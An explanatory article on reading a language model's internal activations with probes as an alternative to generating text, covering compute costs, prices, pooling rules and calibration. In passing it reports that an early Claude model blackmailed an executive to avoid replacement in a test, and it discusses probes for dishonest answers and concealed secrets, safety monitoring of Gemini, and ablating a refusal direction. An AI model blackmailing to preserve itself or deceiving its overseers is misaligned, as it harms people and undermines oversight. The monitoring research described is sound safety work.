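# Reading a language model's internal features instead of generating text: costs, evidence and limits

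## What a language model computes before it writes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each word or word fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write their answers by repeating this calculation, adding one word or fragment each time. To get from the text to the probabilities, the network computes millions of intermediate numbers that users never see. Many of these vary with things people can name, such as the subject of a message, the mood of its writer, or whether the model is about to refuse. One practical proposal is therefore to calculate these things from the intermediate numbers instead of having a model write out an answer, which is slower.

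The engineering is fairly simple, but such a score is harder to interpret because "the state of the model" can refer to the text the model has processed, what it represents about that text, or what it is about to do.

### From a message to the first word of a reply

A customer might write to a shop's automated assistant, "Three weeks and still no refund. Nobody answers my emails. I want my money back today." Software cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and adds a few control tokens that mark where the customer's turn ends and the assistant's begins. This example assumes a total of 30 tokens. The details of the computation depend on the model, and the example uses LLaMA 2-13B, a model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. It has 40 layers, vectors of 5,120 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, according to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of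 the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*.

Each token enters the network as a vector, an ordered list of 5,120 numbers. Every layer then revises every vector in two steps. The attention step adds information from earlier positions to each vector, so the vector at "back" can reflect "refund" and "three weeks". The feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. The numbers that the network computes at a given layer and token position are called activations, or the hidden state. With one vector per token and layer, the refund message yields 30 × 40 × 5,120 activations, about 6.1 million. One run over the input, from the first layer to the last, is called a forward pass.

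Attention lets each position draw only on its own token and those before it, so the vector at "Three" contains no information about the refund. Only the vectors at the end of the message and at the control tokens after it can reflect the whole message. The last prompt token, typically a control token such as the colon in "Assistant:", matters most for the reply because the model computes its output from the vector there. It multiplies the final layer's version of that vector by a matrix with one column for each of the 32,000 tokens, then converts the results into probabilities that sum to 1. For the refund message, "I" might receive 0.55 and "Sorry" 0.1. The serving software draws a token from this distribution or takes the most probable one.

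All of this happens in prefill, the stage in which the model processes the prompt. Because the whole prompt is available from the start, the hardware can process all its tokens in parallel. Gschwind's *AI: It's All About Inference Now* describes this as a single step. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) notes that prefill also produces the first token of the reply. The remaining tokens come from decoding, in which the software appends each new token to the text and runs another forward pass to get the next one. A cache of results from earlier positions saves the model from reprocessing the prompt each time, but every new token still goes through all 40 layers. A reply of 200 tokens therefore takes one prefill and 199 further passes, which must run one after another.

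### Reading the numbers instead of the reply

When prefill ends, the reply is one token long and the activations for the entire prompt already exist, so a score can be computed from them without any generated text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) argue that the monitored model produces its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the small classifier that reads them. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) make explicit that this requires a model that is already answering users. A shop that wants to sort last year's emails has no existing activations to use, so it must run a prefill for each email. It also needs access to the model's internals, which an ordinary text interface does not give.

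*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, compares prompting a model with training a classifier on its activations. Asking the model whether a passage contains violence takes extra forward passes but no training examples. A classifier can add almost no computation at run time, but it may need a large labelled dataset because nobody knows in advance what the activations mean.

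A feature is a direction among the activations, a single neuron, or a unit of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that represents activations using a few active units out of very many) whose activity correlates with a concept people can name. A direction is a list of 5,120 numbers. Multiplying it entry by entry with an activation vector and adding up the products measures how far the vector points in that direction. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, averaged the activations over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average across emotions. After some further cleaning, they used the resulting vector for "angry" as the angry direction.

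A probe learns its direction from labelled examples. To build one for angry customers, an engineer runs a few thousand messages through the model and saves a vector of activations **x** for each. An optimiser then looks for weights **w** and an offset *b* such that σ(**w**·**x** + *b*) is near 1 for the messages that people marked as angry and near 0 for the others, where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. For LLaMA 2-13B, such a probe has 5,121 adjustable numbers, compared with 13 billion in the model. At run time, a new message counts as angry if its score passes a threshold the engineer chooses. Most probes are linear like this one, though some are more elaborate. "Readout" means any score computed from activations, whether from a probe, a concept direction or a sparse-autoencoder unit.

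The usual measure of a readout is its AUC (area under the curve, also AUROC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe scores five messages for anger. The two angry ones get 0.9 and 0.4, and the three calm ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The angry message scores higher in five of the six possible angry-calm pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

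This figure doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it useful for comparing methods, but it makes them look somewhat better than they are in practice. To catch both angry customers, the shop has to set its threshold below 0.4, and then it also flags one of the three calm ones, a false positive rate of 33%. McKenzie and colleagues found the same problem with probes that detect high-stakes conversations, where a bad answer could do serious harm. Their preferred design had a mean AUC above 0.95 on development data. But when they held the false positive rate to 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model they tried as a monitor.

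### From diagnostic to detector

Researchers first built probes to find out what networks had learned. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on word vectors to test for grammatical and semantic properties, and to work a year later on the hidden states of a translation network. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied probes to image recognition. It compares them to thermometers, which can take readings in many places without disturbing what they measure. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, probe error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer probed. In a deliberately bad 128-layer network with a shortcut past the first half, the probes showed that no useful signal passed through that half.

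They also fitted probes to a network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, when all its weights were still random. Probe error still fell from 8% to 2% on those random features, so a probe can succeed even where the network has learned nothing. Belinkov's main objection is related to this. The experimenter trains the probe separately from the model, so a good score shows that the activations correlate with a property, but not whether the model uses it.

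That objection matters less for a detector. A shop that only wants to find angry emails can use a correlation, provided it holds on next month's emails. But the shop needs a probe that works on new kinds of text and doesn't flag too many calm customers, and these became the main concerns once companies started using probes. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their findings have informed probes that now screen for cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini. They also found that probes trained on short prompts failed to carry over to long ones, which is why much of their paper is about new probe designs.

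### Three meanings of "model state"

An observer might want to know what the refund message says, for example that the customer demands a refund after three weeks and complains about unanswered emails. Anyone can check a readout of this against the text. Alain and Bengio point out that no layer can add information about the input that the input did not contain. Later layers only put it in a more usable form, much as a photograph of a lion is more useful to a person than the file's raw bytes. Activations are therefore a convenient source for the content of a text, but any other text classifier may work as well.

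A second possibility is what the model represents about the text, the speaker or its own situation. Its activations might represent the customer as furious, though the message has no word for anger, or as entitled to the money. Sofroniew and colleagues give an example in which the representation differs from the wording. A user writes that they feel great after taking some Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams and changed nothing else, the "terrified" direction became more active in the later layers. The user is cheerful in both versions, so the researchers take the activity to reflect the danger of the situation rather than the mood the user expresses. A clinic that used this readout to find frightened patients would therefore flag this user by mistake.

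The model also computes what it will do next. An angry customer usually gets a calm reply, so a readout of the customer's anger is a poor guide to the tone of the answer. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with eight prompts, including a complaint about a useless earlier response, which resembles the refund message. They read the emotion directions at the punctuation near the end of the user's message and again at the colon after "Assistant". The two sets of readings were almost uncorrelated (0.11). They then let the model write 20 tokens. It answered the complaint by thanking the user for being direct. Across the prompts, readings on the reply correlated at 0.87 with readings at the colon and at 0.59 with readings at the user's punctuation.

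The experiment used only eight short prompts, and the researchers measured the reply's emotion by applying the same directions to its activations rather than by asking people how it came across. The results are good evidence that readouts taken a few tokens apart can pick up different things, but weaker evidence about the tone a customer would notice.

Refusals are easier to verify because they appear in the text. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a 2025 study, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. At the end of the instruction, requests grouped by whether they were harmful. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse, so harmful requests that the model accepted appeared among the harmless ones. The researchers also tried steering, which means adding a vector to the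 activations to change the output. They asked the model whether harmless requests could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the "No" in place. The refusal result is weaker evidence, because that direction may just make words like "No" more likely. In an exchange with a reader, the researchers accepted that it works at roughly this shallow level.

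*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) finds a similar separation by a different method. At the control token just before the reply, the directions for refusal and moral disapproval were close to perpendicular in two open-weight models, OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1, and less clearly separate in a third, Qwen2.5. Deleting the refusal direction from OLMo-3 cut its refusals from 25% to zero and barely changed its moral judgements. By analogy, a shop's AI assistant could represent the customer as being in the right and still refuse the refund, perhaps because the company's instructions rule it out. We therefore shouldn't expect a readout of the assistant's judgement about the customer to predict whether it refuses.

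The broad outline of a reply seems much easier to recover from a model's activations than its exact wording. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the prompt activations of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes predicted six properties of the whole answer, such as its length, the animal in a story, or the option the model would choose after reasoning, and they beat chance on all six. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes on ordinary text to predict the token several places ahead. By the eighth place, they did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency. The probes had just 1,000 training sequences, so this does not prove that the information is missing.

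Random sampling sets a stricter limit on prediction, because one prompt can lead to many replies while the activations at the last prompt token are the same for all of them. In 22% of runs of one test by Sofroniew and colleagues, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed an executive to prevent its own replacement. A readout from the prompt could at best estimate that rate, not predict which runs would include blackmail. Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by always taking the most probable token.

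If the shop's staff label messages as angry or not, the resulting probe detects angry messages, however deep in the network its inputs come from. To train a probe that predicts whether the assistant will grant a refund, the shop has to let the assistant answer many messages, several times each if it samples at random, and label each message with what the assistant did.

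## What a readout costs compared with generated text

Language models generate text slowly mainly because their chips spend most of the time fetching data. The weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, are stored in memory next to the processor, which must read them to use them. During prefill, the processor uses each weight it reads for every token of the prompt. During decoding, it uses each weight for only one new token and has to read all the weights again for the next. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, conclude that computing power limits prefill, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, limits decoding.

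A readout skips decoding. How much that saves depends on whether the model has already run the prefill and on how long the generated answer would have been.

### Why decoding leaves chips idle

Patel and Singh use the roofline, a standard model of hardware performance. If a chip can perform *P* operations a second and read *B* bytes a second, and a task performs *I* operations for every byte it reads, the chip's speed cannot exceed the smaller of *P* and *B* × *I*. A model typically stores each weight in two bytes and uses it for one multiplication and one addition per token. Processing *n* tokens together therefore takes about *n* operations per byte, or one when decoding for a single user and 1,000 when prefilling a 1,000-token prompt. A chip that can perform 250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte will use almost none of its computing capacity during decoding and all of it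 during prefill.

*FengHuang* (2025), a proposal for a new memory system, reports that decoding in Qwen3 moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation as prefill. Short prompts narrow this gap. *SPAD* (2025), which models separate chips for the two phases, found that prefill becomes more sensitive to bandwidth when the prompt is very short, for example 64 tokens. The 30-token refund message would therefore use the hardware inefficiently even in prefill.

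### A worked example

Suppose the shop uses a model with 70 billion parameters and vectors of 8,192 numbers. It sends a 1,000-token prompt containing a customer's emails and a request to say whether the customer is angry and why. The answer is 300 tokens long.

A forward pass through a model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 billion operations per token, one multiplication and one addition per weight. A linear probe takes roughly 16,000, from 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions. A sparse autoencoder with 65,536 units has one direction for each unit, so computing all the units takes about 1.07 billion operations, or 0.8% of the forward pass. In the simplest designs, a single unit can also be computed by itself, which takes no more operations than a probe.

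We can convert operations to seconds by assuming eight chips that each perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and read 8 terabytes a second, which are round numbers close to those of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The prefill takes 1,000 × 140 billion operations, which the eight chips together can do in about 0.009 seconds.

For decoding, *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives a formula for the shortest possible step:

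*t* = (*W* + *K*) / *B*

Each step takes at least (*W* + *K*)/*B*, where *W* is the size of the weights, *K* is the size of the cache that holds results from earlier tokens, and *B* is the peak memory bandwidth. In a model built like LLaMA 3-70B, the weights take up 140 gigabytes and the cache for this conversation adds about 0.4 gigabytes. At a combined bandwidth of 64 terabytes a second, each step therefore takes at least 2.2 milliseconds. Prefill produces the first token, so the rest of the answer needs 299 steps, or about 0.66 seconds. Writing the answer takes about 75 times as long as processing the prompt, although it involves less than a third of the arithmetic.

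Both times are lower limits, because the chips also have to exchange partial results at every layer and the software adds delays. If each phase ran at half its theoretical speed, prefill would take just under 0.02 seconds and decoding 1.3 seconds.

However, servers usually decode many replies at once, so one read of the weights produces a token for each reply. With 64 conversations like this one, a step reads 140 gigabytes of weights and about 24 gigabytes of caches, takes 2.6 milliseconds and produces 64 tokens. Each answer then uses about 12 milliseconds of the machine's time. Prefill still uses about 9 milliseconds per prompt, because a single prompt already keeps the processors busy and batching helps little.

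The reduction in computing time therefore depends heavily on batching. Replacing the written explanation with a readout would cut computing time by almost 99% for a shop with the machine to itself, but by closer to 60% on a busy server. Batching doesn't shorten the wait in the same way, because each customer's answer still takes 299 steps, or about 0.77 seconds in total on the busy server.

Larger batches help further, but only up to a point. Every conversation has its own cache, and Patel and Singh note that reading these caches keeps the attention step limited by bandwidth at any batch size. They calculate that a 128,000-token conversation in LLaMA 3-70B needs a 43-gigabyte cache, almost a third the size of the weights. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of decoding on many possible chip designs, found that computing power was the bottleneck in only a few cases, such as DeepSeek-V3 with large batches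 and short contexts. In SPAD's simulations, computing power also began to matter for decoding at large batch sizes.

### What developers charge

Most companies rent their models by the token, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. The prices below, in US dollars as of early December 2026, come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Pricing*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The last two columns give the cost, at these prices, of a million requests of 1,000 prompt tokens each, without caching.

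| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output | A million 300-token answers | A million one-token answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $20,000 | $8,040 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $5,000 | $2,010 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $250 | $101 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $20,000 | $8,040 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $10,000 | $4,020 |
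| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $250 | $101 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $10,000 | $4,020 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3.00 | $0.15 | $15.00 | $7,500 | $3,015 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $0.025 | $1.50 | $700 | $252 |

For all but one of these models, an output token costs exactly five times as much as an input token. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so they are poor evidence of what a token costs to produce. Still, the ratio is close to the one in the worked example with 64 conversations, where decoding a token takes about 4.6 times as much machine time as prefilling one.

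Cached input is text for which the server has kept the results of recent processing, such as the instructions that start every conversation with the shop's assistant. It costs 90% to 97.5% less than new input because the server can skip most of the prefill. Anthropic also halves its prices for work that can wait, such as sorting last year's emails.

### Who pays for the prefill

When the shop's assistant is already answering the customer, a probe adds 16,000 operations to the prefill's 1.4 × 10¹⁴. Scoring all 1,000 tokens with a probe adds about a ten-millionth to the arithmetic, and a full sparse autoencoder adds 0.8%. Measurements from deployed monitors are a better guide to the real overhead, because these counts leave out the work of moving activations to the classifier.

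For last year's emails, the shop still has to run the whole prefill and avoids only the decoding. It may be able to reduce the computation further by stopping early. A probe that reads layer 40 of an 80-layer model doesn't require the last 40 layers, and skipping them would halve the arithmetic.

If the shop rents a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, only the developer can attach a probe. The shop could run and read a second model with public weights, but it would again pay for a prefill. The second model's activations might well show that the customer is angry, but they would be much weaker evidence of what the rented model is about to do, since that depends on a different network.

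### Asking for a single word

The comparison so far has been with a 300-token explanation, which favors the readout. Someone who only wants a score can ask the model, "Is this customer angry? Answer yes or no," and compare the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next token. Those probabilities are available when prefill ends, so this one-token answer needs no decoding steps.

At the prices above, the single output token adds half a percent to the cost of a 1,000-token prompt. If the shop has to pay for the prefill either way, a readout could save roughly that much at most. The question adds perhaps 30 tokens to the prompt, which is only another 3%.

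Measurements in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) support this. In one test, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, labelled film reviews as positive or negative with one output token each. The median request took 344.9 milliseconds, of which 342.3 passed before the first token arrived. A million requests would have cost $843, including $10 for output tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote five tokens per answer and was slower overall, but about 96% of its time still passed before the first token. These times include network delays and queues at the provider, so they do not measure prefill alone. A readout would also have to wait for prefill.

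The readout has a clearer advantage when the assistant is already running and the shop wants to know many things about each message. Twenty probes need about 330,000 operations in total. Twenty separate yes-or-no questions of 30 tokens each add 600 tokens of processing, about 60% of the original prefill, even if the server reuses its cached results for the message. The shop could put all the questions into one prompt, but the model would then have to write out twenty answers.

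Closed interfaces also make it harder to get a usable score from a one-token answer. Valdes Gonzalez points out that they typically return only a label, or a likelihood that users can't compare across providers and versions. Without a dependable number, the shop can't easily choose a threshold that limits false alarms. The shop can avoid this problem by running the model itself and reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly.

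A readout again saves a lot of money when the alternative is a model that reasons before answering. Google Cloud bills reasoning at the same rate as other output, and a model that writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before its "yes" produces ten times as much text as the explanation in the worked example. Stopping the reasoning early can also save money for this reason. The reasoning may or may not improve the answer, but its cost doesn't count as a saving for a business that would have accepted a one-word reply.

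### Small classifiers that never write

The shop could also use a much smaller, older model, such as BERT, RoBERTa or DistilBERT. These networks turn text into vectors but do not generate text. An engineer can fine-tune one by adding a layer that outputs a label and training the whole network on labelled examples. In their standard sizes these models have around 100 million parameters, so they need several hundred times fewer operations per token than a 70-billion-parameter model.

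Valdes Gonzalez compared all three with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard tests. On DBPedia, which involves sorting texts into 14 categories, the small models cost $7.03 to $10.90 per million requests. Prompting the large models cost $463 to $2,702, and the highest figure was for prompts that included worked examples. The best small model also scored slightly higher than the best large model, 99.4 to 98.8 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each category equal weight and has a maximum of 100.

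| Test | Best small model (macro F1) | Best large model (macro F1) | Small models, per million requests | Large models, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 94.8 | 96.5 | $12–$33 | $843–$2,120 |
| Short film-review phrases (SST-2) | 94.4 | 94.4 | $5–$8 | $192–$600 |
| News topics (AG News) | 94.6 | 91.4 | $6–$10 | $276–$1,272 |
| Categories (DBPedia) | 99.4 | 98.8 | $7–$11 | $463–$2,702 |

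The small models' advantage in speed is less consistent than their advantage in cost. According to the paper's abstract, they are one to two orders of magnitude better on both, but the detailed results show a smaller lead in speed. On the fairly long film reviews, BERT and RoBERTa had median times of 480 and 622 milliseconds, both slower than GPT-4o. They ran on two rented processor cores with no accelerator, which helps to explain both the low cost and the delay. The cost estimate also assumes that the servers are constantly busy. A shop that receives 500 emails a day would pay mostly for idle time or server startup.

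The cost gap has also shrunk since Valdes Gonzalez collected prices in January 2026. Anthropic now recommends Claude Haiku 5.5 for classification and charges $0.10 per million input tokens, the same as OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Luna. GPT-4o's prompts on DBPedia averaged 181 tokens. At the new price, a million requests of that length with one-token answers would cost about $19, or about $9 with Anthropic's discount for delayed work, which is in the same range as the small classifiers. Classifying the film reviews would cost about $34 at full price, compared with $33 for RoBERTa. These figures assume that the new models split text into about as many tokens as GPT-4o. Valdes Gonzalez did not measure the new models' accuracy on these tests.

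For sorting stored emails, two alternatives to a probe on a large model use little compute and don't require access to activations. Running a 70-billion-parameter prefill for this task would be hard to justify unless the probe were clearly more accurate. On live conversations, the probe adds less compute than either alternative because the large model has already done most of the computation. The probe is also the only one of the three that can use what the assistant has computed about its coming reply.

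### Labels, new versions and serving software

A probe's running cost doesn't include the work of building it, which requires labeled examples. Fine-tuning a small classifier also requires them, and Valdes Gonzalez used between 25,000 and 560,000 training examples per test. A linear probe has far fewer numbers to adjust and may need only a few thousand. At 15 seconds per message, an employee would need about 21 hours to label 5,000 messages. GPT-6.2 Astra could label the same messages, with a 300-token explanation for each, for about $100. The probe would then learn the model's mistakes along with its correct labels, so the shop would still need some human labels to test the probe.

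The shop also has to retrain the probe whenever it changes models. A direction that tracks anger in one version may not track it in the next, because training has changed the weights. New versions come often, and Anthropic has already followed Claude Fable 5 with versions 5.1 and 5.2. The shop can reuse its labelled messages by running them through the new model. In the worked example, the eight chips would process 5,000 prompts in less than a minute at full speed. Checking the new probe and choosing a new threshold will probably take longer than the computation.

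Sparse autoencoders take much more work to replace. Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting neural networks, describes in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* how it collected activations to train one for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. It needed activations for 3 billion tokens, and those from a single layer took up about 33 terabytes after compression. A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second, so ten such machines needed about six hours. These figures exclude the later work of training the autoencoder and finding out which of its units correspond to anything useful.

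Extracting the activations required its own engineering work. Companies run large models on inference servers, programs designed to process as many tokens as the hardware allows. Goodfire explains that these programs merge tokens from unrelated requests into one long list, split long prompts across several passes, and divide the model among GPUs. An activation therefore comes out without a clear record of which customer's text it belongs to. The engineers modified a server called SGLang to keep track of this and to copy activations in the background without delaying the model. They estimate that a simpler approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week.

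Standard software has since begun to support extracting activations. The widely used open-source server vLLM can now pass them to a dummy model, which stores them in its cache so that another component can write them to disk or send them elsewhere. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* lists offline analysis of a model's internals among the uses. Project DMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, written to promote a rival tool, calls the feature "a real step forward" but notes that it saves only hidden states from selected layers, while the rival offers more kinds of internal data.

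For the shop's old emails, saving activations to files and scoring them afterwards is good enough. Scoring live conversations requires connecting a probe to the running server, which may still take custom code. In *vLLM.hook*, an IBM Research presentation, Ko and Chen (2026) say current inference engines have limited support for reading or changing a model's internals, and they offer an add-on for vLLM that does both.

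## How activations are turned into a score

A conversation of 1,000 tokens in an 80-layer model produces 80,000 activation vectors. To turn these into a single anger score, an engineer chooses a layer and some token positions, pools the readings from those positions, and sets a threshold on the result.

### Layer and position

A model's first layers mostly reflect the token being processed, and its last layers increasingly serve the choice of the next token. Engineers therefore usually look for general properties of a text in the layers in between. Tillman and Mossing tested probes at several depths of GPT-4o and got the best results about 75% of the way through. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports its best results from layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. Since there is no standard depth,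 the safest method is to train a probe at each of several layers and compare them on labelled messages held back from training.

The vector at the last prompt token can reflect the whole message, which makes it the obvious one to read. But if the reply doesn't depend on the customer's anger, the model may represent that anger only at the words that express it. Tillman and Mossing addressed this by adding a question after the text, such as whether it contains violence, and training the probe on the last token of the longer prompt. This takes about as much compute as a one-token answer, with a probe replacing the comparison of "yes" and "no". Of their methods, it worked best when labelled examples were scarce. With enough examples, it also beat the model's own yes-or-no answer, most clearly at spotting wrong answers to obscure factual questions.

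### Pooling the scores of many tokens

A linear probe can score each token separately as *s*ⱼ = **w**·**x**ⱼ + *b*, where **x**ⱼ is the activation vector at position *j*. An optimiser can find **w**, as in the earlier example of an anger probe, or the engineer can use the difference of means:

**w** = **μ**₊ − **μ**₋

**μ**₊ is the average activation over the angry messages and **μ**₋ the average over the calm ones. Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion directions in much the same way. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) describes a refinement that multiplies **μ**₊ − **μ**₋ by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. This gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot whatever the message is about.

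Pooling reduces the *n* token scores to one. Suppose a polite conversation of 2,000 tokens contains one angry sentence of 20 tokens, and the probe gives each token in that sentence a score of 4 and every other token −2. The table compares the common pooling rules on three conversations: this one, a 20,000-token conversation with the same angry sentence, and a calm 2,000-token conversation in which a single token scores 4 by accident.

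| Rule | Formula | Angry sentence in 2,000 tokens | Angry sentence in 20,000 tokens | One stray token in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/*n*) Σ *s*ⱼ | −1.94 | −1.99 | −2.00 |
| Last token | *s*ₙ | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Maximum | max *s*ⱼ | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Exponential moving average | max *E*ⱼ, where *E*ⱼ = α*s*ⱼ + (1 − α)*E*ⱼ₋₁ and *E*₀ = 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Rolling mean | highest mean of *s*ⱼ in any window | 4.00 | 4.00 | −1.40 |
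| Attention | Σ *a*ⱼ(**v**·**x**ⱼ), where *a*ⱼ = exp(**q**·**x**ⱼ) / Σ exp(**q**·**x**ₖ) | 1.60 | −1.22 | −1.59 |

The moving average uses α = 0.5, and the rolling mean uses windows of 10 tokens. For the attention probe, **v**·**x**ⱼ equals the token's score, and **q**·**x**ⱼ is 5 for tokens that score 4 and 0 for all other tokens.

An entirely calm conversation has a mean score of −2, so mean pooling separates it from the conversation with the angry sentence by only 0.06. Ordinary differences between conversations would be much larger. Using only the last token's score works no better here, though that score would rise if attention had carried information about the anger forward.

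Maximum pooling finds the angry sentence in a text of any length, but it gives the stray token the same score, and longer texts contain more stray tokens. If each calm token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing the threshold by accident, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is 0.3% for a 30-token message and 18% for a 2,000-token conversation. The moving average and the rolling mean reduce false alarms because they require several high scores in a row. With α = 0.5, one token can move the average only halfway to its own score, so a threshold of 2 would separate the angry sentence from the stray token.

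An attention probe has two trained directions. The query **q** determines each token's weight, and **v** determines what the token contributes to the score. The probe can give polite tokens very little weight, but never zero, so in the 20,000-token conversation their combined weight exceeds that of the sentence. To catch harmful requests buried in long prompts, Kramár and colleagues therefore replaced the weighted average with a design called MultiMax, which takes the highest score along each of several directions and adds them. They also found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long inputs.

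The best rule depends on how the property is spread over the text. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules for detecting high-stakes conversations. The three best rules were attention, a similar weighted average and the plain mean, with little difference between them. Using only the last token did consistently badly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. But on Tillman and Mossing's tasks, averaging the activations over all tokens was much worse than reading the last one.

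Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that averaging over wider windows can hurt or help. They used a method that turns activations into written descriptions, and tested it on Qwen3-8B. In one test, the model had to conceal a secret word. The descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than elsewhere, so wider windows made it steadily harder to recover. In another test, the model invented a fact after a tool failed. Signs of the invention appeared throughout the invented passage, and wider windows helped detect it until they extended beyond that passage.

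### Calibration and threshold

When σ turns a pooled score into 0.9, the share of such customers who are angry may be far from 90%, because engineers often train probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. If only 2% of the shop's customers are angry, the 9-to-1 odds behind that score must be multiplied by 2/98, which gives a probability of about 16%. The shop can check calibration by grouping labelled messages by score and counting the angry ones in each group. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes were imperfectly calibrated, so they treated the median score, rather than 0.5, as the point of greatest uncertainty.

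The shop can choose a threshold without calibrated probabilities. To limit false alarms to 1%, it can score a large set of calm messages and set the threshold above 99% of the scores. With only 200 calm messages, the threshold would depend on the two or three highest scores. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of false alarms and misses, with the most weight on false alarms. They used different kinds of text for this than for the final test, to avoid tuning the thresholds to it.

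Positive examples of rare problems may be hard to find. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples, using spam emails for Gemma-2-9B and dishonest answers for Llama-3.3-70B. They compared balanced training sets with sets that included every available negative example, 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty. For the five best probe designs, the extra negatives raised AUC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, this gain almost disappeared. The extra negatives also helped less when probes trained on emails were tested on text messages, where AUC rose by 0.012 but the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 3 percentage points. Doubling the positive examples with spam written by GPT-4o-mini helped about as much as doubling them with real spam, but adding enough generated spam to increase them ten- or twentyfold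 made the probes worse on average.

These results probably overstate how well the method works. To separate the probe's errors from the model's, the researchers tested the spam probes only on emails that Gemma classified correctly when asked. A one-token answer from Gemma would therefore have been right on every test email. The study is good evidence that a few examples can locate a distinction the model already makes, but it doesn't show that a probe would outperform asking the model.

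### When the same text gives different numbers

Activations vary slightly with the way a server runs the model. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum, and that order can change with the number of requests in a batch. Number formats also differ in precision. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether these differences matter by training 768 sentiment and spam probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and changing the batch size and number format.

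At the last prompt token, the verdict changed for 0.076% of emails. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size typically moved the activations by about 1% of their length. A shift that small can change the verdict only if the message's score was already very close to the threshold.

Generated text is less stable. The model chooses each token from a vocabulary of over 100,000, and the two most probable tokens are often nearly tied. A rounding error can then change which one it chooses, and every later token depends on that choice. In bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, and by the twentieth token the outputs differed for 25% of inputs. In float32, a more precise format that takes twice the memory, the tokens never differed.

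Probes that read the twentieth token changed their verdict in 12.9% of cases where the generated texts had diverged, but in only 0.15% of cases where the texts matched. Changes in the text therefore account for most of the changed verdicts. Although 2.8% of verdicts changed at the twentieth token, overall accuracy moved by an average of only 0.31 percentage points, because new errors and new correct answers nearly cancelled out.

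Khatri used two fairly easy tasks and batches of at most 16, and expects safety probes with strict false-alarm limits to be more sensitive. The main lesson for the shop is to save the assistant's actual reply if it wants to check a score later, because rerunning the conversation may produce a different reply.

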